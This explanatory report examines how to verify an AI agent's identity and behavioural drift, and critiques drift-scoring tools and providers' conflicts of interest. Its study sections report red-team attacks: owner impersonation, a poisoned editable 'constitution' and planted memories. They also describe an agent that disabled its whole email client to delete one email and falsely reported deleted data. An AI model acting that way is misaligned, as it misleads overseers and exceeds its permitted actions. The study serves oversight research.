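# Independent verification of an AI agent's identity and behavioural drift

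## What an agent's identity is and why it can change

An AI agent is a language model combined with instructions, tools and stored memory so that it can take actions such as sending email, editing files and making payments. Many agents keep memory between sessions, so an agent's behaviour can change while its name and account stay the same. Verifying an agent's identity therefore means checking both which agent performed an action and whether that agent still behaves as it did at its last assessment.

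Suppose a firm approved an agent in January to check and pay supplier invoices. Staff tested it on some old invoices, found its decisions sound and connected it to the payments system. In June an odd payment goes out, and the firm wants to know whether this is still the agent it approved. The name is the same and the login works. The monthly report from the agent's supplier gives a low "drift score", a single number for how far an agent has moved from a recorded baseline. These facts don't settle the question, partly because the agent the firm approved was made up of more than one thing.

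### The parts of an agent

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat channels, tools and memory files. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty invited researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights are public, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the agents, Ash and Flux, shared a model and differed mostly in the text stored in their files.

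Three parties can alter such an agent without its users seeing. The developer trains the model. The host runs the agent's software and can change its inputs, its outputs or the model itself. The memory provider stores what the agent keeps between sessions.

| Part | What it is in an OpenClaw agent | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that produces each response | The developer, by updating it; the host, by switching to another |
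| Instructions | Text files on persona, working rules and the user, which the software puts before the model on every turn | The host; with these settings, also the agent |
| Tools | Email, a command line, web access, a chat account | The host, which grants access; the companies behind the email and chat services |
| Memory | A long-term memory file and a dated log for each day | The agent, which writes it; whoever stores it |
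| Host's software | The program that assembles the model's input and runs scheduled tasks | The host; the program's authors, through updates |

The rows overlap more than the table shows. Ash could rewrite its own working rules as freely as its memory, because both were plain text in one directory. The software also controls how much of that text reaches the model. By default, OpenClaw truncates each of these files at 20,000 characters and loads the long-term memory file only in private sessions. An agent can therefore have its long-term memory in a private chat and lack it in a group channel an hour later, even if no file has changed.

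In this study, the person who set up an agent also hosted it and kept its memory. A commercial supplier may instead rent the model from one company and the memory store from another. The firm with the invoices probably controls none of the five parts and has no guarantee of being told when one of them changes.

### Two senses of identity

Credential identity is proof that the holder of a particular key or account is acting. Behavioural continuity means that an agent still acts as it did when it was last assessed, within normal variation. An agent can easily have one without the other, though people tend to expect them together, as is usual with a human employee.

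Suppose that by March the invoice agent has stored a note that one supplier's invoices need no second check. It now pays bills it would have held back in January, but its key is still valid and every system it logs into still accepts it. Suppose instead that the agent handles every invoice as before, but the host replaces its key as a routine security measure, so a check that relies on the old key fails.

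Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that current mechanisms authenticate the container of an agent's identity (a token, a certificate, a signed description) but leave its content unexamined. Their strongest example is an agent that picks up hostile instructions mid-session. Its token is correctly signed and its model matches the registered fingerprint, but it is now working for somebody else. The container is often poorly managed too. In an industry survey they cite, 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treated agents as separate holders of an identity. With a shared key, a valid login does not show which agent logged in. Copying adds another difficulty because one credential can serve hundreds of simultaneous copies of the same agent.

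In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish "thin" identification, which ties an AI's action to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identification, which picks out a persisting agent with stable, coherent goals. A credential helps with thin identification if someone has recorded who owns it. Thick identification requires more than behavioural continuity because goals cannot be inspected and, as Arbel and colleagues note, two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Behavioural continuity is a weaker notion but easier to test. Any test has to allow for normal variation, since a model can respond differently to the same input, so one strange decision is weak evidence that the agent has changed.

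### Model, memory or conduct

Whether the June agent is still the same agent depends on what makes an agent the same over time. Arbel and colleagues compare this problem to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one. They imagine an agent that receives updated weights, then modified instructions, then new context, and find no settled point at which the original agent ceases to exist.

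One view is that an agent is its model. A commenter replying to *AI identity is not tied to its model*, a forum post, argues for a similar view, that training fixes a model's values and context only affects which actions look useful for pleasing the user. His evidence is that Claude Opus 4.6, placed in a long conversation full of hateful material, refuses to continue in the same way. The post itself argues the opposite, citing Pith, an agent on Moltbook (a social network for AI agents) that described its move from Claude 4.5 Opus to Kimi K2.5 as "waking up in a different ...". Pith's remark is weak evidence, since a model that reads Pith's memory files will naturally write as Pith. The refusal shows that training sets limits, but not how much an agent can vary within them. For example, an invoice agent could become much more lenient without coming near anything its model would refuse.

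Philosophers have debated the related question of what a person is talking to in a conversation with a language model. Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, locates it in "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads" rather than in the abstract model or the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum essay on the debate, gives his comparison with an online shopping cart, which persists and works reliably although no single machine holds it. Jonathan Birch denies that anything of the right kind persists. According to Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, he argues that each step of a conversation is a separate event that may run in a different data centre, and that the only continuity is the written record. Keeling and Street answer that the character a user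 meets is a real pattern in the exchange, even if several models take turns producing it. Their test is whether treating the character as one thing with beliefs and desires predicts the conversation more efficiently than describing the machinery would. They claim only that this is plausible, and only within a conversation, so applying it to an agent that runs for five months stretches the idea. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks the search for a physical location of the "what" reaches a dead end.

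A relying party, meaning a person, firm or other agent that must decide whether to trust the agent, does not need to settle most of these questions. The firm approved the agent because of how it handled invoices, and what can hurt the firm in June is how the agent handles them then. Whether the approval still holds therefore depends on the agent's conduct. The firm also needs credential identity to know whose conduct it is looking at and whom to call. The dispute between the forum post and its critic still has some practical importance because it affects which changes deserve the closest look. If training fixes nearly everything that matters, a new model should trigger a fresh assessment and a new memory entry rarely should. If context shapes much of the agent's conduct, a firm that watches only for model updates will miss most changes in that conduct.

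### How an agent changes

The most obvious cause of change is a model update. When the developer issues a new version or the host switches to a cheaper model, the agent makes different decisions from the same instructions and memory. An agent may also use more than one model from the start, if the service sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model.

The host's software can change an agent's behaviour without any change to the model or the agent's files. At the start of the February study, the agents' scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people had to prompt the agents by hand. An OpenClaw upgrade on 10 February fixed the fault. After that, the agents could carry out these tasks on schedule without a reminder, although nobody had changed their instructions.

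Owners change an agent's instructions constantly, often for mundane reasons. When Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering messages it had already answered, so they revised the instructions several times and eventually restricted it to unread mail. An agent's tools also affect its behaviour, though less obviously. A researcher asked the agent Ash to delete a single email, but it had no tool for this and, after some discussion, disabled its whole email client. With a delete tool, an agent with the same model and instructions would probably have just deleted the email.

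Memory changes fastest. Agents of Chaos' dashboard *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) covers three of the agents (Ash, Doug and Mira) over 22 days and 335 sessions. In that time they made 707 edits to text files in their workspaces, or about two per session. Of these edits, 71 were to the long-term memory file, or roughly one per agent per day. At that pace, the invoice agent would have edited its long-term memory about 150 times between January and June.

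The pace of edits may well be lower in an office, because these agents had unusual freedom and researchers were pestering them. But only 77 of the 707 edits fell in the sessions behind the documented case studies, so most of the rewriting was not part of a recorded attack. Many edits also went into essays, logs and task lists that may never have affected a later decision. The count shows how often the record changed, and any change in the agents' behaviour has to be measured separately.

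Some of the edits were made under pressure. Ash had published a document naming six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and kept rejecting the remedies Ash offered, until Ash removed names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory. Ash then said the record was gone, although its open conversation still contained all of it. It refused to delete the entire memory file.

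Outside tampering can change an agent even more. A researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had been talking, Ash checked the fixed user ID behind the name and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and, on his orders, deleted its memory and configuration files, took a new name and handed over administrative control. The dashboard preserves one version of the agent's long-term memory from 4 February, before the attack, and two from 11 February, written ten minutes apart. In the last version, the agent is still called "Amber". It became Ash again in a separate recovery session, but the dashboard has no rewrite of the memory file from that session, so anyone relying on those snapshots alone would get the agent's name wrong.

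Another researcher persuaded Ash to save a link to a "constitution" that the two had written together and that he could still edit. He later added "holidays" with special rules, including one on which Ash was to talk other agents into shutting down. Ash refused about half the time, and he reworded the text until Ash complied. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested a narrower kind of tampering in 200 simulated workspaces, planting the attacker's goal only in the memory file so that nothing in the user's request or the working files pointed to it.

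### Wanted and unwanted change

Much of this change is why agents are given memory. Doug taught Mira a way to download research papers, and Mira was more useful afterwards. A firm would also want its invoice agent to have learned something about its suppliers by June. Behavioural drift is a change in how an agent acts that exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same agent. Because such changes can be useful, drift is not a fault in itself, and measuring its size does not show whether anybody wanted it.

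Whether a change is wanted depends on whether someone entitled to make it made or accepted it, and whether the agent still does what the relying party approved it to do. A change can meet one condition but not the other. For example, the host might be entitled to instruct the invoice agent to pay faster, but doing so could leave the firm with an agent it would not have approved. Ash's deletion of the names is harder to classify. The researcher who complained wanted the deletion and had a fair grievance, but he was not Ash's owner, and he was deliberately testing how much he could extract.

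### The parties and their questions

The developer, the host and the memory provider can each alter the agent. The relying party bears the consequences but usually has the least information. The firm with the invoices, for example, has only a login and a monthly report. One company may fill several of these roles, and a supplier that hosts an agent, stores its memory and reports its drift score is assessing its own work. An auditor is an outside party that examines an agent or its records and reports to others. The February researchers were close to being auditors because they had the chat logs, the session records and the successive versions of the files.

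An outside check has to answer three questions. The first is who acted, meaning which agent, under which key and on whose authority. TechRadar's *Who's really behind the login?*, an opinion piece by a manager at the identity company Digidentity, treats authority as a separate check. The second question is whether the memory and history an auditor reads are what the agent really had, with nothing removed or rewritten afterwards. The third is whether the agent's behaviour has changed by more than its ordinary variation. Cryptographic proof can help answer the first two, but the third requires testing the agent itself.

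Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. In the constitution case, the right agent was acting from the right account, and the link in its memory file could stay as Ash had saved it. But the agent's conduct still depended on what an outsider had typed into the linked web page that morning.

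## How a memory provider calculates a drift score

Cathedral is a small open-source service that both stores agents' memories and scores how far the agents have drifted, like the supplier in the invoice example. Its developer, who writes as Mike W, has published enough about it for an outsider to follow most of the calculation. It is not a representative example. It had "20+" registered agents in April 2026, according to its README, and Mike W works night shifts and pays for the server himself. On the project's home page, Cathedral (2026), he describes it as a "speculative, symbolic, and exploratory framework".

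### From stored text to a number

The owner registers an agent with a name and a description and receives a key. At the start of each session, the agent calls "wake". According to the page for Cathedral's Python client, this returns the agent's identity memories, its "core" memories (those with an importance of at least 0.8) and its ten most recent entries. The model reads this text before anything else, so a new session can pick up where the last one ended. As the agent works, it stores new memories, each with text, a category such as "skill" or "goal", and an importance between 0 and 1. A "snapshot" records the memory at one moment. The "drift" function compares the current memory with a snapshot and returns a score from 0 (no change) to 1.

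Cathedral makes this comparison with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. According to *Cathedral*, Mike W's introduction to the service, the software joins each memory's ID, content, category and importance into one string and hashes it. It then sorts these hashes by memory ID, joins them and hashes the result.

Comparing two such hashes shows only whether they match. Changing one comma in one memory produces a completely different final hash, and the size of that difference is unrelated to the size of the edit. However, the page for Cathedral's plug-in shows graded scores, with 0.023 after a week labelled "minor" and 0.341 after a month labelled "significant drift detected". Some further calculation must turn the comparison into a fraction. Neither Mike W's posts nor the package pages give the formula, but a user could look for it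 in the public code.

One plausible method is to keep a separate hash for every memory and calculate the fraction that have changed. If the snapshot held 200 memories and the agent has since rewritten five, the score would be 5/200, or 0.025. This would be a reasonable measure of how much text has changed, but a poor guide to the effect of the changes. A supplier's new phone number would count as much as an instruction to stop checking that supplier's bills. Weighting memories by importance would help only if the importance values were right, and the agent sets those itself when it stores a memory.

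The score also depends on which snapshot is the baseline, and Cathedral's descriptions differ on this. According to the page for Cathedral's local server, the drift function compares the agent with its "last snapshot". In *Anthropic just shipped native memory. Here is what it cannot do*, Mike W describes a comparison with a snapshot from registration. The function may well support both, since a sample output in another of his posts has one figure for each. But the two baselines can give very different scores for the same agent. If an agent rewrites a different 1% of its memory every week and takes a snapshot each time, it scores 0.01 every week against the last snapshot, but would pass 0.2 within six months against the registration snapshot.

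Cathedral has another check, "anchor verify", that also returns a score from 0 to 1. *Cathedral Memory*, CathedralBeta's instructions for agents that use the service, tells the agent to send in its own "core identity definition" for scoring. An agent that saved its original definition and sent it back would presumably get a perfect result, whatever it had done since.

### A memory that grows without changing

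Mike W (2026), in *I've been running an AI agent continuously for 161 days*, reports that Beta, his longest-running agent, had woken 146 times and had an internal drift score of 0.0. He writes that the memory corpus "hashes identically to the baseline snapshot", and that Beta has gained new memories since then through an automatic process that consolidates its memory between sessions.

By his own recipe, the two statements cannot both be true of the whole memory, because adding a memory adds a string to the list and changes the final hash. The hash may cover only part of the memory, as the README suggests when it describes a fixed hash of the agent's "core self". But Mike W (2026), in *Everyone Just Shipped Agent Memory. Here is the Part Nobody Built*, says the hash covers the "entire memory store". The baseline may instead have been a recent snapshot, taken after the additions. Or the score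 may count only memories that someone deleted or altered, in which case 0.0 could be correct and the claim about identical hashes would be wrong.

Whichever explanation is right, Beta's memory grew while its score stayed at zero. This matters because a harmful change can easily be an addition. The invoice agent's note about skipping the second check was an addition, and it could have been stored without changing any older memory. Mike W recommends watching the drift score for sudden jumps to catch poisoned memories, which are false or hostile entries that an outsider has got the agent to store. A score that ignores additions would miss most of them.

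Beta's record does not show that the score works in other cases either. The README reports internal drift of 0.000 over 116 days and 149 snapshots. Beta's core memory may be very stable, but a score that has never changed gives little reason to think it would change if something went wrong. Mike W could test this with little effort by planting a bad memory in a copy of Beta and checking the score.

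### The outside observer

Cathedral also accepts scores from outside. Ridgeline is the service that has observed Beta. Mike W says it tracks the agent's posts, replies and decisions and scores how far they have moved from its early patterns. He has published three pairs of figures.

| Where and when | Internal drift (Cathedral) | External drift (Ridgeline) |
|---|---|---|
| A post on Anthropic's Managed Agents, written after 8 April 2026 | 0.000 | 0.709 |
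| Cathedral's README, April 2026 | 0.000 | 0.66 |
| The post on Beta's first 161 days, about early June 2026 | 0.0 | 0.375 |

Cathedral's score is based on stored text, while Ridgeline's is based on what the agent does in public, which can change even if the memory stays intact.

The scales are also uncalibrated. Both appear to run from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.4 may not mean the same thing on each. To interpret 0.709, a reader would need to know what Ridgeline reports for an agent that has not changed and for one that has changed by a known amount. Mike W gives neither figure, nor Ridgeline's formula. If the formula responds to subject matter, Beta's score could rise because it wrote about different news in April than in January. The fall from 0.709 to 0.375 is equally hard to interpret, since Beta may have returned to its early habits or posted less, or Ridgeline may have changed its method.

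Mike W reads all of these figures favourably. *What Anthropic's Managed Agents memory is missing* attributes the 0.709 to "active social posting, not identity drift". His later post calls the gap between 0.0 and 0.375 "the right outcome", on the grounds that the agent's values held while its behaviour adapted. This could be true, but a hash of stored text cannot establish that an agent's values held. In the same post, he writes that an internal score above 0.5 means "a different agent wearing the same name". Two of Ridgeline's three readings are above 0.5. There is no good reason to apply that threshold to Ridgeline's scale, but he gives no other, so it is hard to know what reading would have worried him.

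Still, Cathedral deserves credit for including a function for outside observations, which Claude Code Marketplaces' *Cathedral*, a directory copy of the README, lists as "/verify/external". The README describes disagreement between the internal and external scores as "itself a signal" and a trust system that only produces green lights as "theatre". Mike W also published external figures that fit poorly with his own scores of zero. But Cathedral lacks a next step after a disagreement, such as having someone else compare Beta's posts from January with those from June.

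The 161-day post gives Beta a behaviour consistency score of 0.75, based on only four sessions logged by Cathedral, three stable and one anomalous. Cathedral also lets one agent look up another before working with it. Mike W's sample reply gives a trust score of 0.94, an internal drift of 0.012 and an external drift of 0.08, and it reveals none of the other agent's memories. That protects privacy, but it leaves the relying party with only the provider's numbers to check, and Mike W does not explain how the drift figures combine into the trust score.

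### The ten-session benchmark

Mike W's main evidence that Cathedral keeps agents stable is a benchmark that uses a different measure from the drift function. *I benchmarked identity drift across 5 AI agent memory architectures* describes how he gave OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini the persona of a research assistant named Meridian. At the start of each of ten sessions, he asked it the same five questions, about its role, the three most important things it remembered about its work, its style and values, its current goals, and who it was (in two sentences).

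He then passed the answers through an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, so one minus the cosine serves as a distance. The drift in session *s* is the average distance between that session's answers and the answers from session 1:

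D(s) = (1/5) × Σ [1 − cos(e(q, s), e(q, 1))]

Here e(q, s) is the embedding of the answer to question q in session s, the sum runs over the five questions, and cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|). Mike W ran the test on five set-ups.

| Set-up | Mean drift | Drift in session 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no memory | 0.1258 | 0.2043 |
| LangChain, conversation buffer | 0.1108 | 0.1754 |
| LangChain, running summary | 0.1025 | 0.1612 |
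| CrewAI, fixed role and backstory | 0.0969 | 0.1533 |
| Cathedral | 0.0106 | 0.0131 |

Mike W says that LangChain and CrewAI, two widely used toolkits for building agents, did not retain memory from one session to the next in this test. He describes the gap between the top and bottom rows as "10.8×", but the ratio is about 15.6 for the session 10 figures and about 11.9 for the means.

The rising drift in the first four rows is odd because a model without memory starts every session from the same point. Its answers in session 10 are a fresh draw from the same range of possible answers as those in session 2, so on average they should be equally far from session 1. Drift should jump at session 2 and then stay roughly flat. Mike W says random variation in the model's answers "compounds over time", but it cannot if nothing carries over from one session to the next.

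Chance could produce one rising line in a single run of ten sessions, but it is a less convincing explanation for four, especially since the session 10 figure is about 1.6 times the mean in all four. More likely, something in the set-up changed as the sessions went on. For example, the prompt may have changed, or text may have leaked from one session into the next. Mike W has posted the raw results and the code, so others could check this.

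Cathedral's low figure has a simpler explanation. The wake function gives the model a description of its identity, memories and goals, and the five questions are about these same things, so the model will give similar answers each time. CrewAI also supplies some text through the role and backstory, but probably not the agent's memories and goals. A fairer comparison would be to paste the text that Cathedral restores into an ordinary prompt, with no memory service. If the drift stayed near 0.013, the low figure would be due to the text rather than the memory service.

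A low score isn't obviously good here, either. Two of the questions cover what the agent remembers about its work and what it is working towards, and those answers ought to change after ten sessions of real work.

When asked in session 10 what it was working on, the Cathedral agent is quoted as replying that the benchmark was complete and that the result was "Cathedral 0.013 vs raw API 0.204". But nobody can calculate the session 10 result until the session 10 answers are in, so either the quotation comes from a later session or the agent's memory already held results from an earlier run. In the second case, the agent may have been reading notes about the experiment that was testing it.

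An average distance of 0.0131 over five questions adds up to about 0.066. Even if the other four answers had not changed at all, the answer about current work could have moved at most about 0.066 from its session 1 version. It is hard to see how an announcement of final results could be that close to what the agent wrote before the benchmark began, unless the results were in its memory from the start.

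The benchmark measures how an agent describes itself, so it could not have caught the change in the invoice agent, which could still call itself careful and thorough while approving one supplier's bills without proper checks. By May, Mike W was also using the benchmark figure for comparison. *Everyone Just Shipped Agent Memory* contrasts 0.013, a sample output of the drift function, with the benchmark's 0.204 for a model without memory. The drift function's number concerns changes in stored text and the benchmark's concerns the wording of answers, so their ratio ("nearly 16x") is meaningless.

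### A score for the user's prompt

Nautilus Compass is also a memory layer and drift detector, this time for coding agents, and its method is fully public. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) starts from the common complaint that, over a long session, a coding agent forgets rules the user gave it or invents agreements the user never made. Compass keeps a list of short sentences called anchors. Positive anchors describe good practice, such as checking that a deployed website loads, and negative anchors describe known mistakes, such as writing a secret key into a file.

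Each time the user types a prompt, Compass embeds it and compares it with every anchor. It averages the cosines for the three closest positive anchors, does the same for the three closest negative ones, and subtracts:

drift(prompt) = closeness to positive anchors − closeness to negative anchors

The average is weighted, and users can shift the weights by marking alerts as right or wrong. A result above 0.05 counts as aligned. A result below −0.032, or a very close match with any single negative anchor, makes Compass add a warning to the model's input. A high "drift" score therefore indicates better alignment, the reverse of Cathedral's scale.

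The formula uses the prompt and the anchors but nothing from the agent. If the invoice agent had run under Compass, the firm's staff would have typed much the same request in January and in June, so with the same anchors the score would have been the same. Compass detects requests that resemble past trouble, which may be useful as an early warning, but it doesn't measure behavioural drift. Wang acknowledges that Compass classifies prompts.

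Wang reports accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good prompt scores better than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The abstract claims an AUC of 0.83 on prompts from real coding sessions that were not used to build the anchors. The body of the paper describes how Wang assembled that test set but leaves its results for later publication. It does report an AUC of 0.8352, but on 100 prompts that Wang wrote, half good and half bad. Adding ten anchors based on the detector's mistakes on those same prompts raised the AUC to 0.9232, and Wang rightly warns that this result cannot show how Compass would do on new prompts.

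Even a true 0.83 would be less impressive in daily use than it sounds. At 0.8352, the best cut-off sorted 77% of the test prompts correctly. If errors were equally likely for good and bad prompts, and 20 of every 1,000 real prompts were bad, Compass would catch about 15 of the 20 and raise about 225 false alarms.

Wang also tested whether the warnings change what a model does. Six models answered 20 bad prompts with and without the warning, and another model graded the answers for safe behaviour. The average grade rose from 0.830 to 0.840, which is well within chance. Of the four kinds of behaviour graded, only resistance to invented agreements clearly improved, from 0.800 to 0.871. One such result in four is modest evidence. Refusal of destructive commands fell slightly, also within chance. Wang suggests that a warning that spells out a dangerous command may make a model more likely to accept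 it.

### Monitoring on other platforms

In April, Mike W described the memory store in Anthropic's Managed Agents, a hosted service for running agents, as a versioned file system that keeps a hash of each memory and a permanent copy of every version. He complained that this shows whether a memory changed but not whether the agent's behaviour did, and that the service offered no drift score. He was writing about a competitor, so his account may be incomplete. His distinction between changes in memory and changes in behaviour is a good one, but it applies equally to Cathedral's drift function.

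AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advises customers to build their own baseline for each agent by recording, over two to four weeks, how often it picks each tool, how often it passes a case to a human and how many tasks it completes. Amazon's monitoring software then flags unusual values. These figures measure conduct, so they would show if an invoice agent stopped referring doubtful bills to staff. But AWS recommends baselines that "evolve automatically", which makes slow change hard to detect. If the agent referred slightly fewer bills each week, the software might treat each new level as normal.

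Some platforms do issue a single drift score. *Drift Monitor*, a page in the documentation of the AI platform FlowX, describes one that combines five measures: response time, amount of text processed, cost, error rate and length of output. The software compares a recent period with an earlier one, such as the last 7 days with a 30-day baseline, and the customer can change the weight of each measure. An agent that skipped its second check might well become faster and cheaper, so the score could move. It would probably not move if the agent did the same amount of work but paid the wrong supplier. A faster server could raise the score even if the agent's decisions did not change.

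Letta, a company that makes memory software for agents, tests conduct more directly. Its "constitution" sets out 17 principles for how agents should treat their memory and identity. One outside model tries to provoke an agent into breaking a principle, and another judges the result. Letta runs each test six times per model, with and without its own instructions to the agent, which gives some idea how much results vary by chance. Letta wrote the principles and has an interest in showing that its instructions work, but the models that probe and judge come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The test compares different models rather than the same agent over time. To measure drift, someone would have to save the test cases, run them on the same agent in January and June, and check whether the difference was larger than the usual spread between runs.

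## Why the keeper of the record is a weak judge of it

The supplier in the invoice example stores the agent's memory and also reports how much the agent has changed. Doing both creates several conflicts of interest, even if no one at the supplier lies, and they need different remedies.

### Where storing and scoring conflict

The most obvious conflict of interest is commercial. A memory provider sells continuity, so a low drift score is evidence that its product works, and a high one may lose it the customer. Even an honest engineer will look for a bug in the scoring code after seeing a score of 0.4, but will probably move on after seeing 0.02. Over a year, the team fixes the bugs that raise the score and leaves many of those that lower it.

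The provider may also have caused the change it is scoring. Memory software affects an agent's behaviour by selecting what to keep from a conversation and what to show the model next time. *Sycophancy is a design choice*, a post by Zep, which sells agent memory, discusses data from the AI company Writer on how often a stored preference shaped a creative answer that it should not have determined. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, this happened 47.3% of the time when the prompt simply included the earlier conversation, 57.1% with Zep's memory and 87.3% with its competitor Mem0's.

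Zep blames a rule in Mem0's software that extracted memories only from the user's messages. If a user made a false claim and the agent corrected it, the store kept the claim and dropped the correction. Zep has an obvious interest in this explanation. It also points out that the test required the model to answer only from its memories, which probably exaggerated the effect. Mem0 has since changed its software to store facts from the agent too. Under the old rule, an invoice agent that refused a supplier's request to skip the second check could have remembered only the request. If the agent's behaviour drifted as a result, the provider would have had to suspect its own design to explain why.

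The provider also chooses the baseline, the metric and the threshold above which a score counts as drift. Each choice can be reasonable and still make the product look better than it is. Measuring against a recent snapshot, as Cathedral can, hides slow change. A provider that sets its threshold after looking at its customers' usual scores will tend to put most of those scores in the safe range.

Finally, the provider controls the evidence that could prove it wrong. In *No AI memory benchmark tests what actually breaks*, Hendrickson describes asking ChatGPT to compare his workouts with earlier ones. It cited sessions that did not match what he had logged, and he could not tell whether the model had invented them or the stored data had changed. He argues that most memory systems overwrite old entries without keeping a history. He could see that some entries in his own database had changed within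 six days, but only because he had backups from the start and end of that period.

Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* says that since April 2026 the step that extracts memories has only added entries. Hendrickson, who is building a rival tool, describes Mem0 as a system that merges or replaces memories, which is out of date at least for that step. But Mem0's customers still read the stored history from Mem0's servers. If a faulty data transfer damaged the baseline and the current memory in the same way, the two would match and the drift score would be low despite the damage.

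### The lowest of ten readings

A small calculation shows how far honest measurements can mislead. Suppose an agent's true drift is 0.20. Because its answers vary from run to run, each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The provider's staff measure the drift ten times and publish the lowest result. For ten independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean:

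expected report = 0.20 − 1.54 × 0.05 ≈ 0.12

The published figure is about 40% too low, although nobody altered a measurement. If the provider issues a warning at 0.15, a single measurement would fail to trigger it for this agent 16% of the time, but the lowest of ten would fail 82% of the time. Taking more measurements increases the error if only the lowest is reported. With a hundred, the expected figure falls to about 0.07.

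Few people would do this knowingly, but it can happen gradually. A team might try several embedding models and a few baselines, then keep the version that "looks most sensible". The bias is smaller if all the versions score the same answers, because their errors partly coincide. A milder habit is to treat every reading above 0.20 as a possible glitch, repeat it once and keep the second result, whatever it is. That alone lowers the average reported value to 0.18. Publishing the average of all ten readings would remove the bias, and that average would usually be within about 0.02 of the true value.

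### Self-review and the bookkeeping ban

Accountants have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Their international code of ethics distinguishes a self-interest threat from a self-review threat. Self-interest is the risk that a financial or other interest will improperly influence an accountant's judgment. Self-review is the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate their own or their firm's earlier work or judgments when relying on them in current work.

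Self-review can cause trouble even when no money is at stake. A bookkeeper who puts a cost in the wrong category in March will probably still think it belongs there in December, because their reasoning hasn't changed. A memory provider that wants to sell low scores faces a self-interest threat. It also faces a self-review threat, because it has difficulty noticing that its own software changed the agent, and that threat would remain even if it gave the scores away.

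Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 201 bars a firm that audits a public company from also keeping its books or providing several other services, including valuations and the design of financial information systems. An auditor that had made the entries would be checking its own work, and investors would lose the second opinion they thought they were getting. The rule is strictest where many outsiders rely on the accounts, and accountants can often do routine bookkeeping for private companies they audit, with safeguards.

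The comparison with a memory provider holds in the most important respect, which is that the provider both keeps the record and judges it. A mistake in how it keeps the record therefore tends to carry over into its judgment. If its software silently drops some entries, a score it calculates from the same database cannot reflect the loss.

In other respects the comparison is too harsh. A memory provider does not normally claim to be an independent auditor. Its drift score is more like the accounts every company is expected to prepare for itself, and the mistake is to treat them as audited. Scoring can also be more mechanical than accounting. Anyone with the formula and both versions of the memory can repeat the calculation and should get the same number, so it matters little who did it first.

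But a memory provider's position is worse than a bookkeeper's in two ways. The sales and payments in a company's books also leave traces at banks, customers and suppliers, while some of what an agent's memory records, such as a preference the agent worked out for itself, may leave no trace anywhere else. The memory also guides what the agent does next, so a provider's mistake may lead the agent to make a wrong payment, not just misstate a past one.

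### What happened in drug research

Nobody seems to have compared provider-run drift scores with independent ones across many agents. The best evidence on how much it matters who pays for a test comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies funded in other ways. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers compared more than 8,000 trials.

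Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that the product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would do so at the first ratio. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

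The usual signs of poor method do not explain the gap. Cochrane found no difference in how the studies assigned patients to groups or followed them up, and the sponsored studies were more often properly blinded. The sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less often with their own results, which suggests that some of the bias enters in the write-up. A relying party who checked only whether a provider followed good procedure could miss this kind of bias.

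One weakness of such comparisons is that companies may fund trials of better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addresses this by examining psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs under different sponsors. A drug still appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer funded the trial. In her example of two antidepressants, reported by ScienceBlog, Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Wyeth, Effexor's maker, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Three trials is a very small sample, but her wider analysis supports the same conclusion.

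Oostrom found that differences in dosage, length and patients explained little of the effect. Publication bias, in which favourable trials are more likely to be published, was important. Publishing only the lowest of ten drift readings would create the same bias. She suggests that pre-registration, where researchers announce a trial before running it, may be an effective remedy. Sharing the funding might also help, though the evidence is thinner. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). However, the sample included only highly cited trials, and companies may have shared the cost of the riskier ones.

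These ratios do not transfer to drift scores. Drug trials have much more money at stake, which might make the bias stronger there. But they also have regulators, blinding and public registers, which drift scores generally lack.

### Models that grade their own answers

A drift score may also depend on a language model's judgment, for example on whether two answers amount to the same decision. If the judge is the same model as the agent, the software itself relies on a form of self-review.

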